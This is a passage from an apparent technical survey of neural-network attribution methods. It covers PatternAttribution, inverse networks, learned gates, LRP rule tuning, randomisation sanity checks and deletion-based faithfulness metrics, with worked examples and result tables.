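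The denominator scales the pattern so that w·a₊ = 1.

PatternNet estimates the signal in the image by running the ordinary gradient pass with a₊ in place of the weights. PatternAttribution instead replaces the weights with the elementwise product of w and a₊. The pattern then acts as a learned gate on each connection, although its values can be negative or larger than 1. Because the products wᵢ·a₊ᵢ add up to 1, every active unit passes on exactly the relevance it received.

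LRP computes a unit's shares from the activations below it, whereas PatternAttribution uses the same shares for every input. Under PatternAttribution, two images that activate the same units and select the same max-pooling positions therefore get the same map, apart from its overall scale.

Unit 2 of the three-unit network also has the weights (1, −1), so it shows how much the fitted rule depends on the data. The pattern rows use data in which a linear pattern is exact, so that a₊ equals a:

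| Rule for unit 2 at x = (2, 1) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP rule | 2 | −1 |
| z-plus rule | 1 | 0 |
| Pattern fitted to x = y·(1, 0) + ε·(1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Pattern fitted to x = y·(0, −1) + ε·(1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Pattern fitted to independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance | ½ | ½ |

The unit and the input are the same in all five rows. Changing only the dataset moves all the credit from x₁ to x₂. Applying the fitted rule to images from a new source may therefore give an explanation that reflects the old source.

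For VGG-16, Kindermans and colleagues estimated the patterns on half of the ImageNet training images. They scored each type of pattern by how well the best linear predictor could recover a unit's output from the part of the input that the pattern assigned to the distractor, where worse prediction meant a better pattern. They fitted this predictor on the other half of the training images and reported results on the 50,000 validation images. In the higher layers, the weights did hardly better than random directions, while the fitted patterns did much better throughout. The two-part ReLU version did best in the fully connected layers and about as well as the simple linear estimate in the convolutional layers.

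Their second test replaced the highest-scoring 9×9 patches with the average colour and tracked the predicted probability. The two-part version caused the fastest drop by a large margin. The simple linear estimate did worse than gradient times input and a rule based on the weights, and beat only a random order. Measuring the first score on held-out images would not have predicted this failure, because the linear estimate did well there too. That score measures one unit at a time, while replacing patches tests the whole backward pass. A different kind of test revealed a weakness in PatternAttribution, whose maps barely change when a network's later weights are changed.

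### Learning to invert each layer

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, fit the backward pass as a chain of inverse layers. Training starts with the score of one class and works downward. At each layer, a linear map learns to reconstruct the layer's original activations X from the signal S that has arrived from above. In a fully connected layer, the best map has the closed form

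W = cov[X, S] · (cov[S, S] + λI)⁻¹,

where λ is a small constant that prevents overfitting. In a convolutional layer, training fits new transposed filters, and at max-pooling the method uses recorded positions, as the deconvnet does. The attribution is the product of the fitted maps.

At the top of the network, S is a single number, and W reduces to cov[X, S]/var[S] when λ is negligible, which is the linear pattern that Kindermans and colleagues derived. Further down, PatternNet fits each unit separately to its own pre-activation, while the inverse network uses all the incoming signals jointly. If two units detect the same feature, the joint fit can divide the reconstruction between them.

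The fitted chain is the same for all images, and without gates it gives almost the same map for every image of a class. Deng and colleagues adapt it to the individual image with ordinary hard ReLU gates, which set the signal to zero at every unit that was inactive in the forward pass.

The name refers to mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The stated aim is for the reconstruction to keep as much information about the input as the output has. That aim does not determine the inverse, because any one-to-one function of the output meets it, even the output itself. Deng and colleagues replace it with squared reconstruction error, which then determines the result. They justify the replacement by assuming that the variables are normally distributed.

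They also ran the reconstructed inputs through the original networks. The class scores differed from the originals by 10.1% and 16.5% on average for two networks trained on handwritten digits, and by 21.1% for one trained on small photographs. They call this property completeness, but it concerns the output for a reconstructed input and does not require the attribution scores to sum to a particular value.

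On ImageNet, Deng and colleagues inverted mainly the classifier part above the last convolutional layer, once for each of the 1,000 classes. The result is a 7×7 map, enlarged to the size of the image. They then measured the share of top-scoring pixels inside the object's bounding box:

| Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.345 | 0.368 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.398 | 0.456 |
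| Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.512 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.499 | not available |
| SmoothGrad | 0.518 | 0.541 |
| Inverse network | 0.648 | 0.662 |

Grad-CAM is the closest comparison because it also enlarges a coarse map from the upper layers, and the inverse network clearly beats it. But Deng and colleagues fitted the inverse on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and measured localisation on about 5,000 validation images, so the two sets apparently overlap. The fitting did not use the bounding boxes, which limits any advantage from the overlap. Localisation scores also do not show what the network used.

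### Predicting gates from hidden states

A trained network can also produce new gates for each input. Michael Schlichtkrull, Nicola De Cao and Ivan Titov introduced GraphMask in 2020 for graph neural networks, in which connected nodes exchange messages. In the same year, De Cao, Schlichtkrull, Wilker Aziz and Titov introduced DiffMask for the tokens of a language model. In both methods, a small network takes the hidden states of the model under study as input and predicts which messages or tokens are unnecessary. One version of Schulz and colleagues' information bottleneck also uses a trained network to produce gates for each input.

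These gates act in the forward pass. If m is a message or a token's embedding, the model receives

z·m + (1 − z)·b,

where z is the gate and b is a replacement vector learned along with the predictor. A replacement learned in this way is less likely to disturb the model than a vector of zeros. The explanation consists of the gates that stay open.

A gate that is exactly 0 removes the message completely, but a hard gate has no useful derivative for training. Both methods use the hard concrete distribution, which Christos Louizos, Max Welling and Diederik Kingma introduced in 2017 for pruning neural networks. The predictor outputs a number α for each gate. Training then draws a random u between 0 and 1 and computes

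s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + α) / τ) and z = min(1, max(0, 1.2·s − 0.1)).

The second step stretches s slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the excess, so a good part of the probability falls on exactly 0 and exactly 1. With τ = 2/3, the chances are:

| α | Gate is exactly 0 | Gate is in between | Gate is exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% |
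| 3 | 1% | 19% | 80% |

Gate values between 0 and 1 let a gradient reach α. A gate is nonzero with probability sigmoid(α + 1.6), which is smooth in α, so training can directly reduce the expected number of open gates. Wang and colleagues instead penalize the sum of the gates, which falls whenever the gates shrink, even if none closes.

Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's output within a chosen distance of the original. A multiplier on this constraint rises when the masked output is outside that distance and falls when it is inside, which allows more gates to close.

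Fitting gates separately to each input can satisfy the same condition in a misleading way. Suppose a model has to decide whether a list contains more 8s than 1s, and the list is 8, 1, 8, 5, 8, 1. The answer is yes, and it stays yes if only one 8 is left. An optimiser that fits gates to this list alone will drop everything except one 8, although the model had to count every 8 and every 1. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and their colleagues call this hindsight bias, because the optimiser uses an already known answer to choose what to drop.

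A shared predictor applies the same function to the hidden states of every input. In the early layers, the state at an 8 does not yet contain the final answer, so the predictor cannot use it to identify which 8s are safe to drop. The safe policy across many lists is to keep all the 8s and 1s and drop the 5s. On a synthetic counting task of this kind, Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that gates fitted to each example missed most of the relevant connections, while the shared predictor recovered nearly all of them.

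This protection weakens in later layers, where the hidden states may already contain the answer, and a large predictor could compute the answer itself. Sharing may also make the predictor choose badly on unusual inputs. Running the masked model reveals only the errors that change the output.

### Tuning a single constant

LRP's own rules have settings that someone has to choose, such as β and γ. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, show why extreme values cause trouble. They write the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 + β. After t layers, the positive scores can add up to as much as

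2^(t−1) · (1 + β)^t.

The total stays at 1 with β = 0, but with β = 1 and ten layers its limit is 524,288, with negative scores cancelling nearly all of it. This is a worst case, but it means that scores can be far larger than the output they explain.

The gamma rule has the opposite problem, since it becomes unstable when γ is too small. If P is the sum of a unit's positive contributions and N the size of its negative ones, the rule divides by (1 + γ)·P − N, which can come close to zero. Unit 3 of the three-unit network receives −2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂ at x = (2, 1). As a ReLU it is inactive and has no relevance to divide. A GELU unit with the same inputs would output about −0.16 and could receive some, which it would divide as follows:

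| γ | Divisor | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 20 | −19 |
| 1 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| 10 | 9 | −0.22 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 99 | −0.02 | 1.02 |

Binder and colleagues prove bounds on the scores under the condition that N/√γ < P, or equivalently γ > (N/P)², for every unit with any positive contribution. Unit 3 needs a γ above 4, and a unit whose negative contributions are 30 times its positive ones would need more than 900. If the whole network uses one γ, the most unbalanced unit determines how large it must be. But a large γ brings the rule close to z-plus at all the other units, so raising γ for stability loses evidence against the prediction.

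Binder and colleagues presented this work at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026. The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports deletion tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with three classifiers. Faithfulness fell when β was too high or γ too low. For one photograph and the transformer SwinV2-Tiny, the supplement gives γ = 10 as an example of a value that is too low and γ = 1,000 as an appropriate one. Hand-set rules commonly use γ below 1, far less than either value.

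The supplement also includes an automatically tuned version called lifted γ. Its tables compare how quickly maps settle when one averages them over altered copies of an image. The figures below are for 100 noisy copies and γ = 100. They give the gradient's error divided by the LRP rule's error, so a value above 1 favours LRP:

| Network | Plain γ | Lifted γ | Plain γ, maps scaled to equal length | Lifted γ, maps scaled to equal length |
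|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.1 | 470 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 255 | 463 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| SwinV2-Tiny | 470 | 22,493 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

The ratios are enormous mostly because gradient maps contain larger numbers. After scaling, lifted γ still does better than plain γ on all three networks, but it beats the gradient on only two. The automatic tuning makes the rule more stable, but this does not show that its maps are faithful, since a map that never changed would also be stable.

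### Choosing rules for each model

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, select whole combinations of rules by their measured faithfulness. They study Cell2Sentence, a family of language models that receive gene names as text, ordered by activity, and scGPT, a transformer built for gene data. Both take the gene activity of a single cell as input, and a linear classifier on top of each model predicts the cell type.

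For the faithfulness score, they remove genes in order of relevance and track the score of the predicted type. They do this once from the least relevant gene and once from the most relevant, and subtract the area under the second curve from the area under the first. A higher value is better, but the values are not comparable between models:

| Method | Cell2Sentence, Pythia-410M | Cell2Sentence, Gemma2-2B | scGPT, blood cells |
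|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, detached attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP's attention rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

Detaching the attention weights worked better on the Gemma model, and AttnLRP's rules worked better on the other two, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the better option for each model. They also varied the other rules by model, applying both the half rule and the identity rule to the Gemma model and neither to scGPT.

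Such differences are to be expected partly because LRP depends on how a network is wired. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) cites earlier work in which two networks computed the same function but received different LRP attributions. For positive inputs, one network might output x₁ directly, while another might compute h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂ and output h₁ − h₂. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, both output 1. The z-plus rule attributes the whole output to x₁ in the first network, but attributes two thirds of it to x₂ in the second, although x₂ has no effect on the output. A rule that does well on one architecture may therefore fail on another, which is a good reason to choose the rule separately for each model.

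### Selecting and judging by the same score

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same evaluation to choose LRP over other methods and then to choose its rules, and they describe no separate set of cells for making these choices. The highest score in such a search tends to overstate how good the chosen method is, because it is partly due to luck. Four optional rules and two ways of treating attention allow 32 combinations. If all 32 were equally faithful and each measurement had an independent random error of 0.05, the best one would appear about 0.10 better than its true value. The actual effect would be smaller because all combinations run on the same cells, so their errors would be correlated.

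This has little effect on the conclusion that LRP suits these models better than Integrated Gradients, because both versions of LRP beat Integrated Gradients on every model. The choice between the two attention rules is less certain, because the better one leads by 4% to 15% and the table gives no margins of error.

Scoring the chosen rule on new cells would remove the part of its lead that is due to luck, but not a flaw in the score itself. If deleting genes creates inputs unlike any the model saw in training, some rules may rank genes by how much their absence disrupts the model's output, and they would do the same on new cells. The choice of score also matters, since tuning the Routing Game for localisation made it worse at pixel flipping on new test images.

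Rezaei Jafari and colleagues provide more useful evidence by comparing the relevance scores with marker genes, which biologists use to identify cell types. The scores ranked these genes far better than gene activity did. They did not use the marker lists to choose the rules. However, the comparison tests the model as well as the explanation, since a faithful explanation of a model that relies on a shortcut would miss the markers.

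In another model, which predicts how a cell responds when one gene is altered, they removed the input that specifies the altered gene. The relevance LRP had assigned to this input had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the size of the resulting changes in the output. They also replaced AttnLRP's rules with detached attention weights in part of that model, and the two resulting sets of gene rankings had correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 with the originals. When the second-best rule gives nearly the same ranking as the best, it matters little whether the choice between them was due to chance.

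## Whether an explanation depends on the model's weights and the chosen class

An attribution map can score well on deletion tests and still hardly change when the network's upper layers or the chosen class change. One direct test for this is to replace trained weights with random values, and another is to compute the map for a different class on the same image.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the cascading randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They compute a map on the trained network, replace the top layer's weights with random values and compute the map again. They then randomise each lower layer in turn, recomputing the map each time, until no trained weights remain. On the image classifier Inception v3, this took 17 steps. Another version randomises a single layer and leaves the rest intact, which isolates that layer's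 effect.

Each new map was compared with the original using several measures. Spearman correlation compares how the two maps rank the pixels, using either signed or absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and equals 1 for identical maps. The HOG measure correlates the edge directions in the two maps.

They also trained a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it fitted more than 95% of the labels. It could only memorise them, so a map that depends on the real relation between images and labels should look different for this network.

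The gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM did not change under cascading randomisation, however many layers were random. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug that kept these maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their corrected version, guided backpropagation still did not depend on the later layers, so the original result was overstated but not wrong.

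For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depends on the measure. After the weights in several blocks were randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible and the correlation of absolute values was still high. The signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The measures differ because both methods multiply by the input, so a pixel with value 0 scores 0 under any weights. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) found that, on images, a local variant of Integrated Gradients that omits this multiplication is sensitive to the weights.

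A map that fails these checks can't help anyone debug the randomised layers, since it would look the same if they were broken. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate this with an edge detector, which uses no model but produces pictures much like some attribution maps. Passing the checks shows much less, since a map of fresh random noise would pass every time. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient.

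### Changing the class

The Random Logit test compares explanations for different classes from the same trained network. Sixt and colleagues computed one map for the correct class and one for a randomly chosen class, then measured the SSIM between them. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses the same definition for satellite image classifiers. Satkiewicz and colleagues use Pearson correlation instead and treat the score as a check of target specificity, not faithfulness.

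Maps for two classes can legitimately be somewhat similar, because both classes can depend on the same part of an image. But on VGG-16, the z-plus rule gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". After Sixt and colleagues scaled both maps to between 0 and 1, the absolute differences added up to only 0.000371.

A large difference between two maps can also mislead. Deng and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between the maps that deep Taylor decomposition produced for two classes. The maps were almost the same if both class scores had the same sign. If only one score was negative, that class's map was all zeros, which made the distance large. The average distance could therefore be fairly large even though neither case involved any class-specific detail.

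### How the starting signal is lost

Sixt and colleagues traced the z-plus failure to its shares never being negative. In the three-unit network at x = (2, 1), these shares are (2/3, 1/3) for unit 1 and (1, 0) for unit 2, while unit 3 is inactive. Every map is the output times a weighted average of these two pairs. The output weights can therefore move the share of x₁ only between 2/3 and 1, so x₁ ranks first for every class that either unit supports.

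More layers narrow the range further. Suppose every layer multiplies the signal by the matrix

A = ⅓ · [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

Each multiplication preserves the sum of the two entries and divides their difference by 3. Two opposite starting signals then develop as follows:

| Layers | Start (1, 0) | Start (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) | 0.8 |
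| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (0.519, 0.481) | (0.481, 0.519) | 0.997 |
| 5 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | 0.99997 |

The product of many such matrices approaches one in which every entry is ½. This matrix has rank one, which means that all its columns point in the same direction. Any rank-one matrix can be written as cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors, and multiplying it by a starting signal v gives

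cγᵀv = (γᵀv) · c.

The starting signal affects only the number γᵀv, so it can change the size and sign of the map but not its pattern. Randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a whole map, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the original with the inverted map for the z-plus methods and kept the higher SSIM.

A product of non-negative matrices provably converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit that has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. The identity matrix doesn't meet this condition because its columns are orthogonal, and multiplying by it loses no information. A 1×1 convolution doesn't mix positions, so it loses the signal only within each position. Larger filters also mix neighbouring positions, though more slowly than a dense layer. The theorem describes an infinite product, so how much information a real network loses has to be measured.

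Negative entries make it possible to keep the starting signal but don't guarantee it. The matrix ⅓ · [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] also drives every start toward a single direction, (1, −1), unless the start's two entries are equal. A rotation, such as [[1, −1], [1, 1]]/√2, keeps the two starts at right angles through any number of layers.

### Which methods failed

Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence to measure the loss directly. They replace the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, carry both down by the same rule and record the cosine similarity between them at each layer. A value of 1 means the two vectors differ at most in size. They used 200 images with five random vectors each, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network.

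| Method | Starting signal lost? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| z-plus, including deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backprop | Yes | Shares are never negative |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | Yes | Observed despite some negative shares |
| PatternNet | Yes | The patterns in a layer point in similar directions |
| PatternAttribution | Yes, more slowly | Observed, without a proof |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvnet, RectGrad | Yes | A gate removes negative or low signals |
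| Basic LRP rule | No | Equals gradient times input |
| DeepLIFT | No | Positive and negative contributions mix |

The failing methods generally reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, although an alpha-beta rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less on VGG-16. Convergence did not require a deep network, since the median similarity for z-plus was above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network. The methods divided in the same way on the other two tests. On Random Logit, the failing methods had an SSIM very close to 1, while the others, including gradient-averaging methods such as SmoothGrad, scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

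DeepLIFT carries positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight transfers signal from one stream to the other. Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange by restricting the positive stream to positive weights and the negative stream to negative weights. The altered method converged, as the theory predicts. This experiment is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the comparison between methods, because it changes one feature of a single method.

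Two common remedies do not solve the underlying problem. Composite LRP uses the basic rule in the dense layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, its maps changed with the weights, but mainly in the brightness of whole regions, while the detail inside them stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the composite rule did not prevent convergence across the image. Contrastive methods, such as contrastive excitation backprop, increase class sensitivity, but Sixt and colleagues expect that sensitivity to disappear again in a network with more dense layers.

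They also accept that the loss may be harmless in some applications. If local features in a brain scan predict Alzheimer's disease and nothing in the scan is evidence against it, the later layers may add little to the explanation.

### Noise and legitimate similarity

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. They also ran an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on occlusion, but guided backpropagation did worse than all three on randomisation.

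They give two reasons for the conflict. The first concerns noise. One factor of SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, σ_AB is 0 and the factor is close to 0. For example, with variances of 0.05 and C = 0.0009, it is about 0.009. A method that produces pure noise therefore gets nearly the best possible score, and part of the gradient's good score may come from its own noise.

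The second reason is that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no weights above them can make the output depend on it. Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, and areas such as a lake surface and grass stayed irrelevant in the LRP maps. Skip connections preserve even more structure. Randomising one convolution near the top of ResNet-34 left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones. The relevance through the skip connection stayed practically the same, and only the weaker part through the randomised convolution changed.

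Large activations also tend to remain important under random weights. Suppose a unit with random Gaussian weights receives equal numbers of large and small activations, and the large ones are ten times the size of the small ones. If the large activations together make a positive contribution, the chance that the small ones together contribute at least as much is about 3%. With 100 small activations for each large one, the chance rises to 25%. The theorem covers only one unit, and Binder and colleagues rely on examples for whole networks.

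They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank two methods that both pass. They also suggest leaving out pixels that do not affect the lower layers' output, or the part of the explanation that comes through skip connections. These corrections depend on the architecture, so the test would no longer be universal.

The objections weaken the rankings more than they weaken Sixt and colleagues' result. The Random Logit test keeps every trained weight, and the cosine measure uses neither random weights nor SSIM. If the lower layers ignore a lake, that justifies low scores for the lake in both the cat map and the dog map, but it doesn't justify giving the cat and the dog the same relative scores in both. The occlusion results follow only one class's prediction, so they don't show whether those relative scores should be the same for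 both classes.

The result of a sanity check also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks on tasks where only one object determined the label. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed the check, and their maps highlighted the relevant object. Because the networks had learned different tasks, their lower layers could differ too. The result therefore shows that guided backpropagation can reflect training, but not that it depends on the last layers.

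### Repairs to the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two changes. Smooth MPRT (short for model parameter randomisation test) uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise. Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps and asks whether explanations become more complex after full randomisation. If ξ measures a map's complexity, the score is

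(ξ(random model's map) − ξ(trained model's map)) / ξ(trained model's map).

*REPEAT* (2024) explains that a high positive value is desirable, because it means that the random model's explanations are more complex.

This avoids the problems of SSIM but ignores which inputs receive the scores. For example, if a map gives four inputs shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and randomisation moves the 0.7 to another input, the entropy stays the same. With entropy as the measure, the test score is then 0, although the map now favours a different input. If randomisation makes the shares equal, the entropy rises by 47%, whether or not the original map favoured the right input.

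Other measures can disagree just as sharply. After five layers in the matrix example, the two signals have a cosine similarity of 0.99997, but they rank the two entries in opposite orders, so their rank correlation is −1. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar conflict for a vision transformer with a built-in explanation. After randomisation, the map's cosine similarity to the original was 0.963, but the rank correlation was negative and the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, about the level expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative scores, since any two of them point in roughly the same direction.

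*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found the reverse for its SplitLRP method. When it randomised the last three layers of VGG-16, the rank correlation stayed at about 1.00 and HOG at about 0.99, but SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. A change in scale or contrast that kept the pixels' ranking could produce these results, so the low SSIM alone is weak evidence that the method depends on those layers.

### Different paths behind similar maps

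*Playing the Network Backward* compares the backward calculations themselves. In its games, a backward pass defines a probability for every path from the output toward the inputs. If P and Q are the path probabilities in two networks, the Hellinger distance between them is

H = √(1 − Σ √(P(path) · Q(path))),

where the sum covers all paths. H is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they share no path. Each step depends only on the current position in the network, so one backward pass computes the sum without listing the paths.

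Under cascading randomisation, H rose at the first random layer and then levelled off near its value for fully random models. That value is below 1 because paths that stop early can coincide. Among paths that reach the input layer, H is about 1. Attribution maps often changed less. On ViT-B/16, the map of the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original after full randomisation, the highest of any method tested. No trained weights remain by then, so the similarity must come from what the two networks still share, mainly the image and the architecture.

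The paper concludes that the map still fails, and that the distance H locates the loss between the backward calculation and its projection onto pixels. The matrix A shows how this can happen if its entries are read as the probabilities of a random walk, with one walk starting at each of the two units. A complete path includes its starting point, so the two walks never share one and H is 1. But after five layers, their chances of being at either unit differ by only 0.004, so the final map contains almost no information about where they started.

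H can also be large when two networks compute the same function and produce the same maps. For example, swapping units 1 and 2 of the three-unit network, together with all their weights, leaves its outputs and maps unchanged. But at x = (2, 1), the random walk of excitation backprop then passes through unit 2 instead of unit 1, so the two networks share no path and H is 1.

### When the gates can be refitted

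With learned gates, the tester must decide whether to refit the gates after randomising the weights, a problem these tests were not designed for. No study appears to have tested how much refitting contributes to a pass, so the argument here is an inference from how the methods work.

If we apply Yang and colleagues' method to a random classifier, its optimiser will search for pixels whose dimming lowers that classifier's score, and the map will probably change. But a map made of adversarial evidence would change as well. A changed map is therefore weak evidence that the gates describe the trained network's computation, since it may have changed only because the optimiser had a new objective.

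Refitting the gates can change the map even when the weights stay the same. In the three-unit network, gate settings with the same loss gave x₁ scores of opposite sign, so two runs could end with different maps. A fair test would refit the gates several times on the trained network and count only the change after randomisation that exceeds the variation between those runs. Keeping the old gates on the random network avoids this variation, but those gates still carry information about the weights that randomisation removed.

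The closest experiment is in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), which removes parts of the network separately for each image. It applied cascading randomisation on 1,000 ImageNet images and compared pixel rankings before and after. It reports that coarseness alone makes maps from the original and randomised networks look more alike, and that RectGrad fails in the same way as guided backpropagation. Such a comparison can't separate the effect of new weights from the effect of a new selection of parts to remove.

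Random Logit has the same weakness when a method fits new gates or a new inverse for each class. Deng and colleagues report that their inverse network clearly distinguishes a dog from a cat in the same picture, but fitting each class separately would produce some difference between any two classes. The "cat" map's position on the cat is more useful evidence, because a random difference between fits would not put it there.

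A failure is still informative, especially if the map hardly changes even after the method is refitted to the new weights. PatternAttribution's convergence also shows that a rule estimated from a trained network's data can still be insensitive to that network's later layers.

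## Whether an explanation identifies what the model uses

An attribution map that changes with the weights and the class can still highlight inputs the model doesn't use. To test this, researchers change the inputs or internal components that rank highly in the map, run the model again, and compare the change in the output with the change predicted from the map.

### Deleting and keeping inputs

A deletion test replaces inputs with a neutral value such as zero, starting with the highest-scoring one, and records the output after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. An insertion test starts from a blurred or empty input and restores the highest-scoring inputs first, so a larger area is better. Sarpong and Commey also list two measures, common for text, that use a fixed number k of inputs:

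comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without its top k inputs)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top k inputs)

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, but the two measures can disagree when inputs are redundant. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) equals 1 at (1, 1), and it still equals 1 if either input alone is set to zero. For k = 1, comprehensiveness is therefore 0 for every ranking, as if neither input mattered. Sufficiency is also 0, which correctly indicates that one input is enough.

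In the three-unit network at x = (2, 1), setting x₁ to zero raises the output from 1 to 2, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it to −2. Gradient times input and the soft gates Φ(z) both rank x₂ first, so zeroing the inputs in ranked order takes the output from 1 to −2 to 0, and the area under the curve is −0.75. The z-plus rule and guided backpropagation times input rank x₁ first, so the output goes from 1 to 2 to 0, and the area is 1.25. The test correctly rates the first pair of maps as better, but it can't distinguish the maps within each pair because it uses only the order of the scores.

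### Predicting the size of a change

Infidelity, one of the metrics in the pullback tests, also judges the size of the scores. It is the mean squared difference between the drop that a map φ predicts for a random change I, which is I · φ, and the actual drop, f(x) − f(x − I). Here φ holds scores per unit of input, like a gradient. If the scores already include the multiplication by the input, the predicted drop from removing some inputs is the sum of their scores. The three-unit network allows three removals:

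| Removed | Actual drop | Gradient times input | Soft gates | z-plus | Guided backpropagation times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −1 | −2 | −1.69 | 0.67 | 2 |
| x₂ | 3 | 3 | 2.84 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.33 | 0.17 | 3.30 | 5.67 |

The soft gates do best, although their scores don't add up to the output. The error is 19 times as large for the z-plus scores, which do add up to it. This property, called conservation, guarantees a correct prediction only when both inputs are removed.

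No additive map can match all three rows. The separate drops are −1 and 3, which add up to 2, but removing both inputs lowers the output by only 1. The inputs interact through the units they share, and a list with one number per input cannot represent that interaction.

The best compromise depends on which changes the test makes. Sarpong and Commey give the map that minimises Infidelity,

φ* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[I · (f(x) − f(x − I))],

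which is a least-squares fit to the observed drops. If the three removals are equally likely, the best scores in the example are −1.33 and 2.67, with an error of 0.11. If the test never removes x₁ alone, gradient times input has an error of exactly 0 and beats the soft gates, whose error is 0.02. An Infidelity score therefore means little without a description of the changes behind it.

### Inputs unlike the training data

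Greying out pixels in a deletion test produces an image unlike any the classifier was trained on. The classifier's score may therefore fall because the image is strange, rather than because the missing pixels mattered. Sarpong and Commey report that this effect can account for all of a map's apparent success on the test.

A random ranking provides a partial check, since it shows how much damage the same amount of deletion does anywhere. Jantsch and colleagues included one in their tests of LTP on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each cell below gives the area under the probability curve when they zeroed the top tokens (lower is better), followed by the area when they kept only those tokens (higher is better):

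| Method | Facts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.2 / 22.8 | 50.6 / 52.4 | 84.4 / 85.9 |
| Gradient times input | 12.6 / 21.3 | 34.1 / 63.2 | 82.7 / 84.3 |
| Attention in the last layer | 5.3 / 24.8 | 22.0 / 82.0 | 79.7 / 91.6 |
| Mean attention weight | 6.6 / 25.8 | 17.1 / 89.5 | 79.9 / 91.4 |
| LTP | 5.8 / 33.9 | 17.7 / 92.5 | 69.3 / 99.5 |

Gradient times input is hardly better than choosing tokens at random on two of the three datasets. Subtracting the first value from the second gives it a total of 8.7 on facts, compared with 8.6 for random tokens, and 1.7 on film reviews, compared with 1.5. At deletion, attention in the last layer does slightly better than LTP on facts, and the mean attention weight does slightly better than LTP on reading comprehension. LTP still leads overall on both datasets because the tokens it keeps preserve the answer better.

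Deleting random tokens is an imperfect control because they are scattered, while important tokens are often next to each other. Deleting a whole phrase may disrupt a model more than deleting the same number of isolated words. A stricter control would delete a block of the same shape elsewhere in the text or image. Jantsch and colleagues reduced a related problem on the two longer datasets by deleting tokens only from the supporting passage or review, which left the sentence just before the answer intact.

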